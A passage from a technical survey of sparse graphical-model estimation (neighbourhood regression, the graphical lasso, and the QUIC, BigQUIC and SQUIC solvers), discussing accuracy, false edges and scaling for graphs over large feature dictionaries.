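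Meinshausen and Bühlmann put one regression at about n × p × min(n, p) operations. For 131,072 features and a billion tokens, that is 17 quintillion for a single feature. Once S is available, most of these operations can be avoided. If a feature has 100 selected neighbours, checking whether any other feature should join them takes about 13 million multiplications. Doing this once for every feature takes 1.7 trillion, about 1,300 times fewer than p³, although a solver has to repeat the checks several times.

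Two shortcuts reduce the number of features that each fit has to consider. Tibshirani, Bien and colleagues (2010), in *Strong Rules for Discarding Predictors in Lasso-type Problems*, solve each regression at a series of decreasing penalties. Let cⱼ be the covariance between feature j and the residual of the fit at the previous penalty, λ₀. For the next penalty, λ, the strong rule discards feature j if

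|cⱼ| < 2λ − λ₀

When the penalty λ falls from 0.11 to 0.10, for example, the rule discards every feature whose |cⱼ| is below 0.09. A feature enters the fit only when its |cⱼ| reaches λ. Since |cⱼ| rarely changes faster than λ, a value below 0.09 is unlikely to reach 0.10 in one step.

The second shortcut is the active set, the features that had a nonzero coefficient at any earlier penalty. The program fits only these, then checks the other features that passed the strong rule, and finally all the rest. If a feature was wrongly left out, the program adds it and fits again, as in the repair for correlation screening, so these shortcuts lose no edges.

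In simulations by Tibshirani and colleagues, the strong rule wrongly discarded an average of at most 0.3 features per fit. These errors were most common when the numbers of variables and samples were similar, and disappeared when variables far outnumbered samples. The combined method made some fits at least five times faster. Tibshirani and colleagues also tested the rule on a text classification problem, using a logistic version of the lasso, and it discarded the vast majority of the variables without error. Only 0.05% of the entries in that data were nonzero, about as sparse as feature activations.

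### The scaled lasso on a graphics processor

Separate regressions can also have separate penalties, which helps with the unequal partial variances that Nguyen and Basu describe. The scaled lasso sets

λᵢ = λ₀σ̂ᵢ

where σ̂ᵢ is the standard deviation of feature i's residual. The program alternates between fitting the coefficients and updating σ̂ᵢ. A formula such as √(4 log p / n) gives λ₀, so there is no penalty to tune.

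Lee, Kim and Yu (2022), in *An efficient GPU-Parallel Coordinate Descent Algorithm for Sparse Precision Matrix Estimation*, fit all p of these regressions together on a graphics processor. Their program goes through the predictors one at a time, updating each predictor's coefficient in every regression at once. The table gives their running times for 1,000 samples, and the ranges cover four kinds of graph.

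| Variables | Ordinary processor | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15–24 seconds | 4–10 seconds |
| 2,000 | 65–100 seconds | 11–21 seconds |
| 5,000 | 480–701 seconds | 57–86 seconds |

In a separate comparison with 1,000 variables and up to 500 samples, the graphical lasso was faster in seven of eight settings. Lee and colleagues attribute the graphical lasso's speed to exact screening, so its advantage would probably shrink in a dictionary with a giant block. Their own program is limited by memory, because it stores a residual for every sample and variable. For 131,072 features and a million tokens, the residuals would take 524 GB even at 4 bytes each. A version that worked from S would not need to store them.

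With 500 variables and 250 samples, fewer than 6.2% of the scaled lasso's edges were false at the two larger settings of λ₀, compared with more than 27% for the graphical lasso and two other methods, whose penalties were chosen by a standard criterion. The scaled lasso missed more true edges at the largest λ₀ than at the smaller ones.

### Two coefficients for one edge

Neighbourhood regression gives each pair of features two coefficients, one from each feature's regression, and neither is the pair's partial correlation. Without a penalty, the partial correlation is the square root of their product, with their shared sign. For A and B this is √(0.5 × 0.4), or about 0.45. But the lasso shrinks the two coefficients by different amounts, and if it sets one to zero, the formula gives zero however large the other is. A ranking of edges by weight therefore partly reflects how much the lasso shrank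 each coefficient.

Lee and colleagues make the matrix symmetric by keeping whichever of the two estimates of each Θij is closer to zero. If one estimate is zero, this excludes the pair, as the AND rule does. The resulting matrix may still not be positive definite. In that case, it is not the inverse of any covariance matrix, it implies that some combination of features has a negative variance, and it has no Gaussian likelihood. A researcher also can't use it to check the excluded pairs, because that check needs the covariances the fit implies.

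One remedy is to use the regressions only to choose the edges, and then fit Θ by maximum likelihood with the entries for all unconnected pairs fixed at zero. This restores symmetry and positive definiteness, but it needs a solver for the whole matrix. Methods such as CONCORD instead fit the two directions of each edge jointly, which makes the estimate symmetric.

Fitting the regressions separately can also reduce accuracy. Friedman and colleagues found that the graphical lasso predicted held-out cells in the protein data described earlier clearly better than separate regressions did when the penalty was light.

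### When the lasso finds the right neighbours

Even with unlimited data, the lasso can select the wrong neighbours. Let N(i) be the true neighbours of feature i, and let k be a feature outside that set. Predict k from the features in N(i) alone, and call the coefficients γkj. Meinshausen and Bühlmann require, for every such i and k, that

|Σⱼ sign(βij) γkj| < 1, summing over j in N(i)

The condition requires that no feature outside the neighbourhood resemble the combined neighbours too closely. If the sum exceeds one for some pair, the probability of selecting a false neighbour approaches one as the sample grows. A graph without cycles always meets the condition.

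A feature hierarchy can violate the irrepresentable condition. Suppose a feature for pedigree shows has a correlation of 0.2 with each of four dog breeds and no link to "dog" except through them. The breeds never fire together, and each accounts for a fifth of the tokens on which "dog" fires. Predicting "dog" from the breeds gives each a coefficient of 0.447, for a sum of 1.79, which exceeds the condition's limit of 1. The lasso adds "dog" as a neighbour of the pedigree feature because one coefficient on "dog" can replace part of all four breed coefficients and lower the total penalty. At λ = 0.05, the coefficient for "dog" is 0.20, while those for the breeds, the true neighbours, shrink to 0.06.

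The AND rule removes this false edge. In the regression for "dog", the relevant sum is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, so the lasso does not select the pedigree feature. The lasso selects the four true edges in both directions, so the AND rule keeps them. The OR rule would also keep the false edge.

The graphical lasso has a similar condition, but for pairs of features. Ravikumar, Wainwright and colleagues (2008), in *High-dimensional covariance estimation by minimizing ℓ₁-penalized log-determinant divergence*, use a matrix Γ with a row and a column for each pair. For Gaussian data, its entries are the covariances between the products xᵢxⱼ and xₖxₗ. If E is the set of true edges plus the diagonal entries, and e is any pair without an edge, they require that

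Σ |Γ(e,E) Γ(E,E)⁻¹| ≤ 1 − α, for some α > 0

This means that the product for a pair without an edge must not be too predictable from the products for pairs in E.

*High-dimensional Sparse Inverse Covariance Estimation using Greedy Methods* (2011) compares the two conditions on a star, where every outer variable has the same correlation τ with the hub. Neighbourhood regression meets its condition for any τ between −1 and 1, but the graphical lasso meets its own only when |τ| is below 0.414. The 0.414 limit is slightly stricter than necessary, because with unlimited data the graphical lasso starts to add false edges at small λ only when τ exceeds 0.5.

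Suppose two specific features each fire on 49% of the tokens where a general feature fires, independently of each other on those tokens. Each has a correlation of about 0.7 with the general feature, and they correlate at 0.49 with each other. At λ = 0.1, the graphical lasso shrinks both 0.7 correlations to 0.6, so the general feature accounts for only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the 0.49. The remaining 0.13 exceeds λ and produces a false edge between the specific features. Neighbourhood regression shrinks only one of the correlations, so the general feature accounts for 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The remaining 0.07 is below λ, so it produces no edge.

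The same difference helps neighbourhood regression remove false edges caused by noise. In the earlier example, where noise raised the correlation between the bridge and start-up features to 0.28, neighbourhood regression drops the false edge once λ reaches 0.06. The graphical lasso drops it only when λ reaches about 0.17, and this larger penalty weakens the true edges more.

Ravikumar and colleagues also describe a counterexample that Meinshausen published in 2008. Features 1 and 4 each have correlation ρ with features 2 and 3. Features 2 and 3 are uncorrelated, and features 1 and 4 have correlation 2ρ². The graph has an edge between every pair except 1 and 4. If ρ is above about 0.23, the graphical lasso cannot recover this graph, however many samples it has. Neighbourhood regression can recover it for ρ up to 0.5, because predicting feature 4 from features 2 and 3 gives coefficients that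 add up to 2ρ. Ravikumar and colleagues did not know whether the graphical lasso's condition is always the stricter one.

Their analysis also asks for more data. If d is the largest number of neighbours and θ the smallest nonzero entry of Θ, the number of samples that guarantees recovery grows in proportion to

- (d + 1/θ²) log p for neighbourhood regression
- (d² + 1/θ²) log p for the graphical lasso

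For a general feature with 1,000 children, d² is a thousand times as large as d. Ravikumar and colleagues suspect that the square comes from their proof rather than the method.

A later paper, *Adaptive Lasso for High Dimensional Regression and Gaussian Graphical Modeling* (2009), proves recovery under a weaker condition for a lasso that penalises each coefficient according to an initial estimate. *Principled Inference in Dense High-Dimensional Linear Models via Local Conditional Sparsity* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still assumes a condition of the original kind for the ordinary lasso, along with a minimum size for the true coefficients.

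### Near-duplicate features

Feature splitting causes a different error, in which the AND rule deletes a true edge. Suppose B and B′ are near-duplicates with a correlation of 0.95, and a third feature, A, has a correlation of 0.50 with B and 0.48 with B′. At λ = 0.2, the three regressions give these results:

| Feature predicted | Neighbour selected | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.30 |
| B | B′ | 0.75 |
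| B′ | B | 0.75 |

Once B is in the regression for A, adding B′ improves the fit too little to offset its penalty. In the regression for B, its near-duplicate B′ leaves almost nothing for A to explain. The AND rule therefore keeps only the edge between B and B′, and A loses its connection to the concept. The OR rule keeps the edge between A and B but not the one between A and B′.

Without B′, both rules would keep the edge between A and B at any λ below 0.5. The graphical lasso also keeps A connected at λ = 0.2, with partial correlations of 0.14 to B and 0.09 to B′. With the eleven San Francisco features, features outside the group could each select a different copy, which would spread one concept's edges over several nodes even under the OR rule.

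If two features were identical, the data could not determine which of them had an edge to a third. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's theory excludes this case by assuming that predicting a variable from all the others always leaves some minimum variance unexplained.

The scaled lasso partly fixes the problem in this example. At λ₀ = 0.2, B's penalty falls to about 0.06 because B′ predicts most of B's activity. The regression for B then selects A, although with a coefficient of only about 0.01, and the AND rule keeps the edge between them.

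The elastic net adds a second penalty, (λ₂/2) Σⱼ βij², to each regression. This penalty is larger for one large coefficient than for two smaller ones with the same total, so correlated features tend to enter together. With λ₂ = 0.5 and the first penalty still at 0.2, the regression for A has coefficients of 0.14 for B and 0.10 for B′. The regressions for B and B′ also select A, so even the AND rule keeps all three edges.

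But the extra shrinkage weakens the adjustment for true neighbours. In the chain from the bridge to the start-ups, the same λ₂ creates a false edge between A and C when the first penalty is below 0.125. The plain lasso never adds this edge in the noiseless chain.

Another option is to group near-duplicates before fitting. Replacing B and B′ with their average gives A a correlation of about 0.50 with the combined feature, and the edge between them returns at nearly full strength. A group lasso keeps the features separate but selects or discards each group as a whole. Both approaches need the groups in advance and hide differences within them, such as a link to another topic that only one of the San Francisco features has.

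### Penalties and error control

Choosing the penalty λ by how well the regressions predict new data leads to too many edges. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove this for a case in which only two variables are related. With the penalty that predicts best, the probability of selecting the wrong neighbours for either of these variables approaches one as the numbers of variables and samples grow. *Inconsistency of cross-validation for structure learning in Gaussian graphical models* (2023) proves a similar failure for penalties chosen by cross-validation, which estimates prediction error on held-out data.

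Meinshausen and Bühlmann instead choose the penalty to limit one kind of error. In the units used here, it is

λ = zσ̂ / √n

where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the predicted feature, and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α/(2p²). Under their assumptions, the probability that the estimated graph joins any two separate components of the true graph is then at most α. This does not limit the number of false edges inside a component. If the true graph of a dictionary is connected, the guarantee says nothing about its edges.

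The guarantee also assumes Gaussian data. For a million features, a billion tokens and α = 0.05, the formula gives a λ of about 0.00024. If each feature fires with a fixed activation on one token in 100,000, two features that fire together on three tokens have a correlation of 0.0003, which is above λ. Even if all the features were independent, about 77 million pairs would fire together on three or more tokens by chance. The graph would therefore have tens of millions of false edges, whereas under the guarantee, it would have a 95% chance of having none.

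Stability selection, which the same two statisticians published in 2010, repeats the fit on many random halves of the data. It keeps the edges that appear in at least a share π of the fits, where π is above one half. If each fit selects q edges on average out of m possible pairs, the expected number of false edges kept is at most

q² / ((2π − 1)m)

For 131,072 features, m is 8.6 billion. With π = 0.9 and 2.6 million edges per fit, or about 40 neighbours per feature, the bound is about 1,000 false edges. The bound assumes that every false edge is equally likely to be selected, but in a dictionary some are much more likely than others. With the OR rule, the false edge between the pedigree feature and "dog" would appear in almost every fit, because it comes from the lasso and not from noise. Near-duplicates cause true edges to be missed. If B and B′ are near-duplicates, and A selects B in half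 of the fits and B′ in the other half, neither edge reaches the 90% threshold.

Knockoff filters aim to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of selected edges that are false. For each feature i, the filter creates an artificial copy of every other feature. The copies have the same correlations with one another as the originals, and each copy has the same correlations with the other originals as its original does. The filter builds the copies without using feature i, so they have no direct link to it. It then fits a regression with both sets and selects an original only if it scores clearly better than its copy. The number of copies that score better than their originals indicates how many selected features are false. To extend this to a graph, the filter repeats the process for every feature and chooses the cutoffs for the score differences together.

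The simplest construction needs at least twice as many samples as features, which a dictionary can easily supply, but it also uses dense p × p matrices, which take 4 TB each for a million features. Near-duplicate features also make it worse at finding edges. B has a correlation of 0.95 with B′, so B's copy must too. The copy's correlation with B is then at least 0.8, which leaves the regression little basis for preferring B to its copy.

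### Estimating only the graph around a target

A researcher interested in a few features doesn't need all p regressions. *Local Graph Estimation with Pathwise False Discovery Control* (Melikechi, Dunson and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts from chosen target variables and works outwards. For each target, the method computes a q-value for every possible neighbour, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the edge is less certain. It keeps the neighbours whose q-values are below a cutoff, then treats each as a new target. It stops following a path when the sum of the q-values along it exceeds a set limit or the path reaches a set length.

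The sum of the q-values along a path is a proven upper bound on the probability that the path is not in the true graph. In one simulation, the q-values along a three-edge path added up to 0.26, so there was at most a 26% chance that the path was wrong.

That simulation had 100 variables and 200 samples, and the methods searched for the graph within three steps of one target:

| Method | True edges found | False edges |
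|---|---|---|
| Local method | 21 | 3 |
| Neighbourhood regression | 22 | 57 |
| Graphical lasso | 12 | 699 |

The graphical lasso used the penalty that gave the sparsest graph in which the target had any neighbours. The target's edges were evidently weaker than many false edges elsewhere, so a single λ for the whole graph worked badly for this target. In the paper's wider simulations, several methods that control false discoveries over the whole graph instead missed many true edges.

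The local method also saves work. If every feature has about ten neighbours, finding everything within two steps of a target takes 11 neighbour searches instead of 131,072, though each search still has to consider the whole dictionary. The largest data set Melikechi and colleagues describe has 10,741 gene, RNA and protein variables measured in 547 breast cancer patients. That is about twice as many variables as in the largest test by Lee and colleagues, but fewer than the 16,384 features in the smallest Gemma Scope dictionaries.

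Near-duplicates could crowd a local graph as they do a shortlist. If the target is one of the eleven San Francisco features, paths to other topics may have to pass through the other ten. Each extra step adds its q-value to the total, so the search could reach its limit before it finds the concept's links to other topics. The researcher could avoid those extra steps by using all eleven features as targets, but would have to identify the near-duplicates first.

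## How is the full likelihood problem solved for a million variables?

Solvers can fit the graphical lasso to a million variables by storing Θ, which is sparse, and computing entries of its dense inverse W only when they need them. This doesn't change the objective, so a fully converged fit has the same edges as the ordinary graphical lasso. But the published fits of this size used very sparse graphs, mostly with large penalties. With a penalty small enough to keep a dictionary's weak edges, the solver needs far more of W, and stopping the fit early can leave indirect links in the graph.

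### QUIC's quadratic model

Most of these solvers build on QUIC, which Hsieh, Sustik and colleagues (2013), in *Sparse Inverse Covariance Matrix Estimation Using Quadratic Approximation*, describe. QUIC is a form of Newton's method: at each iteration it replaces the objective with a simpler function that has the same slope and curvature at the current estimate. If Θ changes by D, the unpenalised part of the objective changes by about

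tr((S − W)D) + ½ tr(WDWD)

The matrix S − W in the first term is the gradient, and the second term contains the Hessian, which describes the curvature. QUIC adds the penalty λ Σ|Θij + Dij| and searches for the D that minimises the total.

This is a lasso problem, which QUIC solves by coordinate descent, changing one pair of features at a time. For features i and j, let wᵢ and wⱼ be their columns of W, and let

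- a = WiiWjj + Wij²
- b = Sij − Wij + wᵢᵀDwⱼ
- c = Θij + Dij

The update sets Θij + Dij to c − b/a moved towards zero by λ/a, or to exactly zero if that move would pass zero. Computing wᵢᵀDwⱼ directly takes about p² operations, but QUIC stores the product DW, which reduces this to about p operations.

QUIC also skips most pairs. An entry is fixed if Θij is zero and |Sij − Wij| ≤ λ, and free otherwise. Updating the fixed entries would leave them at zero, so QUIC updates only the free ones, then reclassifies the entries at the next iteration. For 1,869 genes, Θ has about 3.5 million entries, of which fewer than 120,000 were free after one iteration and about 20,000 at the end. If S separates into blocks, the entries between blocks stay fixed throughout, so QUIC gets the benefit of exact screening automatically.

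The last step is a line search. QUIC tries the full change D, then half of it, then a quarter, and so on, until the updated Θ is positive definite and the objective has fallen by enough. Near the solution, the full change always meets both conditions, and the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each iteration.

On a random graph with 10,000 variables and λ = 0.04, QUIC came within 1% of the best objective value in 804 seconds. None of the seven other solvers in the test did so within 30,000 seconds. QUIC loses its advantage when λ is small and the graph is dense. In that setting, two of the other solvers were faster on 692 genes.

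QUIC needs to hold two dense matrices, W and DW, in memory. At 20,000 variables, about the largest problem that solvers could handle in 2013, each matrix takes 3.2 GB in 64-bit numbers. A server with a terabyte of memory could hold both for 131,072 features, but not for a million.

### Computing the inverse in pieces

BigQUIC, the million-variable solver mentioned earlier, keeps QUIC's iterations but never stores all of W. Hsieh and colleagues made three changes.

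BigQUIC computes columns of W as it needs them. Column wᵢ solves Θwᵢ = eᵢ, where eᵢ is column i of the identity matrix. The conjugate gradient method solves this equation by repeatedly multiplying Θ by a vector, which involves only the nonzero entries of Θ. With a million features and ten edges per feature, Θ has 11 million nonzero entries. If each column takes 20 steps, computing all the columns takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ multiplications, compared with 10¹⁸ for p³.

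Computing the columns separately for each pair would lose most of that saving. This graph has 5 million edges, and each update needs two columns, so one pass would compute 10 million columns instead of one million. BigQUIC therefore divides the features into blocks small enough that one block's columns fit in memory, and updates all the pairs within a block or between two blocks together. It chooses the blocks by graph clustering, so that few free entries cross between them. A feature with a free entry in another block is a boundary node, and BigQUIC has to compute its column again for that block. In the earlier brain-scan example, with 20 blocks and 8,697 boundary nodes, one pass computed about 237,000 columns, compared with the roughly 4.6 million that random blocks would have needed.

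The remaining change is to the line search, which needs the determinant of Θ. BigQUIC removes one feature at a time, using

det Θ = det C × (Θ₁₁ − bᵀC⁻¹b)

Here b contains the entries of Θ that link the first feature to the others, and C is Θ with the first feature's row and column removed. Conjugate gradients compute C⁻¹b without inverting C. Repeating this for every feature turns log det Θ into a sum of p logarithms, and Θ is positive definite exactly when the numbers inside those logarithms are all positive. The calculation needs only enough memory for the nonzero entries of Θ.

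### Errors in the gradient and the Hessian

Conjugate gradients give approximate columns, which BigQUIC uses in both the Hessian and the gradient. Errors in the Hessian may make a step too long or too short, but the solver still converges only where the true gradient meets the conditions for a solution. If the gradient itself is wrong, the solver can converge to a point that doesn't meet them.

Hsieh and colleagues prove that BigQUIC reaches the correct solution if the gradient is exact, the approximate curvature stays between two positive limits, and coordinate descent solves each quadratic problem exactly. They give an example in which an inexact gradient leads to the wrong answer. BigQUIC therefore computes the gradient for the free entries to high precision, once per iteration. It computes the columns for the Hessian less precisely because it has to recompute them many times.

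An error in Wij affects the graph like a change in that pair's penalty. If the computed Wij is wrong by 0.001, the solver may add or drop an edge when |Sij − Wij| is within 0.001 of λ. This rarely matters at λ = 0.5 but could affect every weak edge at λ = 0.001.

### What the million-variable tests contained

BigQUIC solved problems with one million variables in about a day on a machine with 32 cores and 32 GB of memory. It fitted a brain-scan dataset with 228,483 variables, each a small volume of one person's brain, in about five hours.

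| Data | Variables | Samples | λ | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 million | 100 | 0.5 | Two neighbours per variable |
| Random graph | 1 million | 100 | 0.5 | Ten neighbours on average, 90% of edges inside 500 clusters |
| Brain scans | 228,483 | 518 | 0.6 | About 20 neighbours in the fitted graph |

The chain is especially easy because its true correlations are 0.5 between neighbours, 0.25 at two steps and about 0.001 at ten, so most of W is close to zero. The clusters in the random graph suit BigQUIC's blocks. For both graphs, λ was chosen to give about the right number of edges, which is possible only when the true graph is known.

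The small number of samples matters less than it seems, because computing all the covariances takes about 50 trillion multiplications for the 100 dense samples and, by the earlier estimate, 9 trillion for a billion tokens of sparse activations. The billion tokens, however, need far more storage.

Hsieh and colleagues also fitted all 18,435 time points in the brain data at λ = 0.5. They found 60 modules of more than 100 variables, including well-known brain networks and some caused by scanner noise. The modules resembled those found by another standard method. These results are good evidence for the large groups, but they do not test individual edges, especially weak ones.

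### SQUIC's sparse matrices

SQUIC, a later solver, speeds up QUIC by treating S and W as sparse matrices. In *Large-scale Sparse Inverse Covariance Matrix Estimation*, Bollhöfer, Eftekhari and colleagues (2019) report fitting a million variables within minutes on one multicore machine, with recovery rates similar to those of other methods.

SQUIC first discards every covariance below λ, but later computes a discarded Sij if the approximate W has a nonzero entry for that pair. This is safer than a correlation screen. In the earlier example of a true edge with zero correlation, features 1 and 2 are both linked to feature 3. Once the fit includes those two links, W₁₂ is no longer zero, so SQUIC computes S₁₂ and can add the missing edge. The same should happen with "labrador" and "poodle", which are both linked to "dog".

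SQUIC computes the determinant using a Cholesky factorisation, which writes Θ as LLᵀ, where L has zeros above its diagonal. The factorisation succeeds only if Θ is positive definite, and the diagonal of L gives the determinant. L usually has more nonzero entries than Θ, so the software first reorders the features to limit this fill-in. It then groups columns of L that have nonzero entries in the same rows into supernodes, which let it use fast routines for small dense matrices.

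SQUIC also computes an approximate W from L. After rescaling, L has the form I − E, and its inverse is the sum I + E + E² + …. Higher powers correspond to longer chains of features. SQUIC stops adding powers when the changes fall below a tolerance τ, then drops the entries of W whose implied correlation is below τ.

This works well for chains, but clusters and hubs make W dense. Eftekhari, Pasadakis and colleagues (2021), in *Block-enhanced precision matrix estimation for large-scale datasets*, say that the original SQUIC performs well only with extreme sparsity, which most real data lack. Their improved version processes W in blocks. On a clustered graph with 100,000 variables, it ran 2.6 to 9.6 times as fast as the original, with the largest gain at the tightest tolerance. BigQUIC took at least a hundred times as long. For a chain of the same size, the new version used up to 80 GB of memory,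 as much as one dense 64-bit matrix.

The F-score measures how well a method recovers the true graph. It combines the share of reported edges that are true with the share of true edges found, and a perfect graph scores 1. With 1,000 variables and 500 samples, SQUIC scored 1 on chains but at most 0.48 on clustered graphs. The original graphical lasso software and BigQUIC scored about the same, so the errors came from the estimator and the limited data, not from SQUIC's shortcuts. *Gaussian Graphical Models for Functional Connectivity Analysis* (2026) similarly found that six implementations of the graphical lasso gave numerically indistinguishable estimates and differed only in speed.

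### Replacing the inverse with random draws

Atchadé and colleagues estimate W from random samples instead of computing it directly. If z is a draw from a Gaussian distribution with precision matrix Θ, the average of zzᵀ over many draws approaches W. At each iteration, their algorithm makes N draws, uses the average of zzᵀ in place of W in the gradient, takes a small gradient descent step on Θ and applies the penalty.

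The gradient is inexact, but its error is random and shrinks as the algorithm makes more draws in later iterations. That is why the method can still approach the right solution. Making p draws costs about as much as inverting Θ, so the method saves work only if it reaches the desired accuracy ε before N reaches p. Atchadé and colleagues prove that it does when

p ≥ κ²/ε

where κ, the condition number, is the largest eigenvalue of the solution divided by the smallest. For the chain in BigQUIC's tests, κ is about 9, so at ε = 0.01 the guarantee holds from about 8,100 variables. Near-duplicates make κ much larger. Eleven features that all correlate with one another at 0.95, as the San Francisco features might, have a κ of 210 under a very light penalty. The guarantee would then require about 4.4 million features.

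The draws are also too noisy for weak edges. With N draws, each entry of W has an error of about 1/√N. Even with 131,072 draws for as many features, the error is about 0.003, three times the size of the −0.001 correlation between two mutually exclusive features that each fire on one token in a thousand. The method is better suited to dense graphs with strong edges, because it depends less on sparsity than QUIC does.

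### Solvers for graphics processors and supercomputers

A distributed version of SQUIC has handled the most variables. *Distributed Memory Sparse Inverse Covariance Matrix Estimation on High-Performance Computing Architectures*, presented in 2018, describes fits to synthetic and real data with up to 10 million variables on a Swiss supercomputer. Speed rose in proportion to the number of machines, up to 128. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary has about 12 million live features, which is close to 10 million, so the number of variables alone does not rule out fitting a graph to it.

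More recent work has mostly had other aims. *Machine Learning-Assisted High-Dimensional Matrix Estimation* (2026) uses machine learning to improve a solver that alternates between Θ and a second p × p matrix. *A block-coordinate descent framework for non-convex composite optimization* (2026) deals with penalties that shrink strong edges less than the lasso does.

The solver in *Fast nonparametric estimation of sparse precision matrices with a priori sparsity structure* (2026) runs on NVIDIA and AMD graphics processors, though its speed on them has not yet been systematically benchmarked. The computation it needs grows linearly with the number of variables if each has a fixed number of neighbours. But the researcher must supply the pattern of nonzero entries in advance. For a feature dictionary, that pattern would probably come from a correlation or co-firing screen, which would lose the same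 edges as before.

*Large-Scale Sparse Inverse Covariance Estimation via Thresholding and Max-Det Matrix Completion* (Zhang, Fattahi and Sojoudi, 2018) takes the pattern from the links themselves. Its method shrinks each link's covariance towards zero by λ, then finds the matrix with the largest determinant that has those covariances. Under certain assumptions, this gives the graphical lasso solution. The assumptions fail in the noisy bridge and start-up example, where the pair with correlation 0.28 is linked at λ = 0.2 but has no edge in the graphical lasso solution. The method gives that pair a false partial correlation of −0.01.

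### How tolerance and λ change weak edges

Stopping QUIC too early tends to leave false edges between indirectly related features. QUIC usually starts from a diagonal Θ, so its inverse W is also diagonal, and the first iteration adds an edge between every pair of features whose covariance exceeds λ. The result is a thresholded correlation graph, and later iterations have to remove its indirect links.

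The earlier chain from the bridge to the start-ups shows this at λ = 0.1, with the diagonal unpenalised:

| Pair | Partial correlation after one iteration | At the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge and San Francisco | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| San Francisco and start-ups | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Bridge and start-ups | 0.15 | 0 |

A stopping rule based on the total objective can be met while many weak edges are still missing. For p standardised features, the objective is roughly p, so with a million features, a tolerance of one part in a million allows a total error of about 1. Omitting the edge between two otherwise isolated features with correlation r raises the objective by about (|r| − λ)². At λ = 0.0008, an error of 1 could come from omitting about 100 edges between features with a correlation of 0.1, or 25 million between mutually exclusive features with a correlation of −0.001. The stopping rule allows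 either extreme, although a real solver would not put all its error in one kind of edge.

Comparing Sij with Wij for every pair, as in the repair for correlation screening, is a much better test, but it takes longer. Reaching the extra accuracy also takes longer. On the random graph with 10,000 variables, QUIC took 2,951 seconds to come within one part in a million, nearly four times as long as it took to come within 1%.

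SQUIC's tolerance τ also controls which entries of W it keeps. Suppose A and C each have a correlation of 0.03 with B and are related only through B, so their own correlation is 0.0009. At λ = 0.0005, the exact solution has no edge between A and C, because W accounts for nearly all of that correlation. With τ = 0.001, SQUIC drops the entry for A and C from W. It then treats the full 0.0009 as unexplained and keeps the false edge it added in the first iteration. Avoiding this requires τ to be well below λ.

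The number of edges does not show whether τ is small enough. On two sets of cancer gene data, Eftekhari and colleagues tightened τ and found that the number of nonzero entries in Θ hardly changed. But the average number of nonzero entries per row of W rose from about one to 254 in one data set and 768 in the other. A classifier using the estimates became 3% to 6% more accurate, so the tighter tolerance had improved the edge weights.

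Choosing λ involves a separate trade-off between missed and false edges. Hsieh and colleagues tested QUIC on a random graph with 1,000 variables and 500 samples. At λ = 0.12, it found 69% of the true nonzero entries, and about 30% of the entries it reported were false. At λ = 0.075, it found 86%, but more than 80% of the entries it reported were false. Solving the problem more accurately would not have removed those false edges, because they are part of the exact solution.

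With a billion tokens, a much smaller λ is reasonable. In the earlier dictionary of a million features that each fire once in 100,000 tokens, λ = 0.0008 would probably exclude every chance link. Mutually exclusive features that each fire once in a thousand tokens would still have an edge between them, though the penalty would shrink it from −0.001 to −0.0002.

Choosing λ by cross-validation multiplies the work, since ten values and five folds require 50 fits. Eftekhari, Vega and colleagues (2026), in *The Regularization Parameter*, replace this with a formula that gives each pair its own penalty, proportional to

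√((SiiSjj + Sij²) / n)

The formula estimates how much Sij would vary from sample to sample. In tests, it matched the accuracy of cross-validation, recovered edges better and was orders of magnitude faster. But it is exact only for Gaussian data. If two rare features each fire once in 100,000 tokens and fire together on a tenth of those tokens, the sampling error in their correlation is about 100 times the formula's estimate.

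### What would break at 16 to 34 million features

The time for one BigQUIC pass grows roughly with p² if the number of edges per feature stays the same. The table extrapolates BigQUIC's million-variable result to larger dictionaries, assuming the same 2013 processors but a terabyte of memory.

| Features | One column of W | Blocks needed | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 8 MB | 8 | 1 day |
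| 16 million | 128 MB | About 2,000 | 256 days |
| 34 million | 272 MB | About 9,200 | 3.2 years |

Modern hardware and many machines could make these times practical. A dictionary's structure is a more serious problem than its size, because it differs from the structure of the test graphs in ways that affect each solver differently.

Hubs add a manageable amount of computation to BigQUIC. A general feature with neighbours in every block is a boundary node for all of them, so in a dictionary of 16 million features, BigQUIC computes its column about 2,000 times per pass. A thousand such features would add about 2 million column computations per pass, or 13%.

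Hubs cause fill-in in SQUIC's Cholesky factorisation. Removing a feature can create an entry in L for every pair of its remaining neighbours, or about 500,000 entries for a hub with 1,000 children. Putting the hub last avoids this, but no ordering prevents all fill-in when many hubs share the same children. Hsieh and colleagues avoided Cholesky factorisation in BigQUIC because its memory use generally grows with p², even when the number of nonzero entries in Θ does not. At 16 million features, L would take about 1 TB even if 99.9% of the entries below its diagonal were zero. Hubs also fill W. If 1,000 children each have an implied correlation of 0.1 with their parent, each pair of children has an implied correlation of about 0.01, far above any suitable τ.

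Near-duplicates slow down conjugate gradients, because the number of steps grows roughly with the square root of the condition number κ. With a small penalty λ, eleven features correlated at 0.95 would need about five times as many steps as BigQUIC's chain, and at 0.999 about 35 times as many. A large λ limits the slowdown by shrinking the correlations the fit implies, but it also removes weak edges. Merging near-duplicates before the fit, as in neighbourhood regression, would speed up the solver without raising λ.

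## How do cheaper substitutes for the likelihood change the graph?

The graphical lasso takes a lot of computation because the gradient of its log-determinant term is W, the dense inverse of Θ. Faster methods replace that term or skip the fit. Pseudo-likelihood and quadratic losses still adjust each pair for the other features, and they can remove some false edges with less harm to the true ones. Thresholding uses only the covariances. It gives the same edges as the graphical lasso when λ is large enough to leave few cycles, but at the small λ that suits a feature dictionary, it mostly returns a graph of correlations.

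### CONCORD and PseudoNet

A pseudo-likelihood replaces the joint distribution of all the features with how well each one can be predicted from the rest. CONCORD and its extension PseudoNet both do this. Koanantakool, Ali and colleagues (2017), in *Communication-Avoiding Optimization Methods for Distributed Massive-Scale Sparse Inverse Covariance Estimation*, write the PseudoNet objective as

−2 Σ log Θii + tr(ΘSΘ) + λ Σ|Θij| + (λ₂/2) Σ Θij²

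The λ penalty applies only to the off-diagonal entries. CONCORD is the special case of PseudoNet where λ₂, the weight on the squared penalty, is zero. The squared penalty works like the one in the elastic net, so PseudoNet tends to spread an edge across near-duplicate features instead of assigning it to only one.

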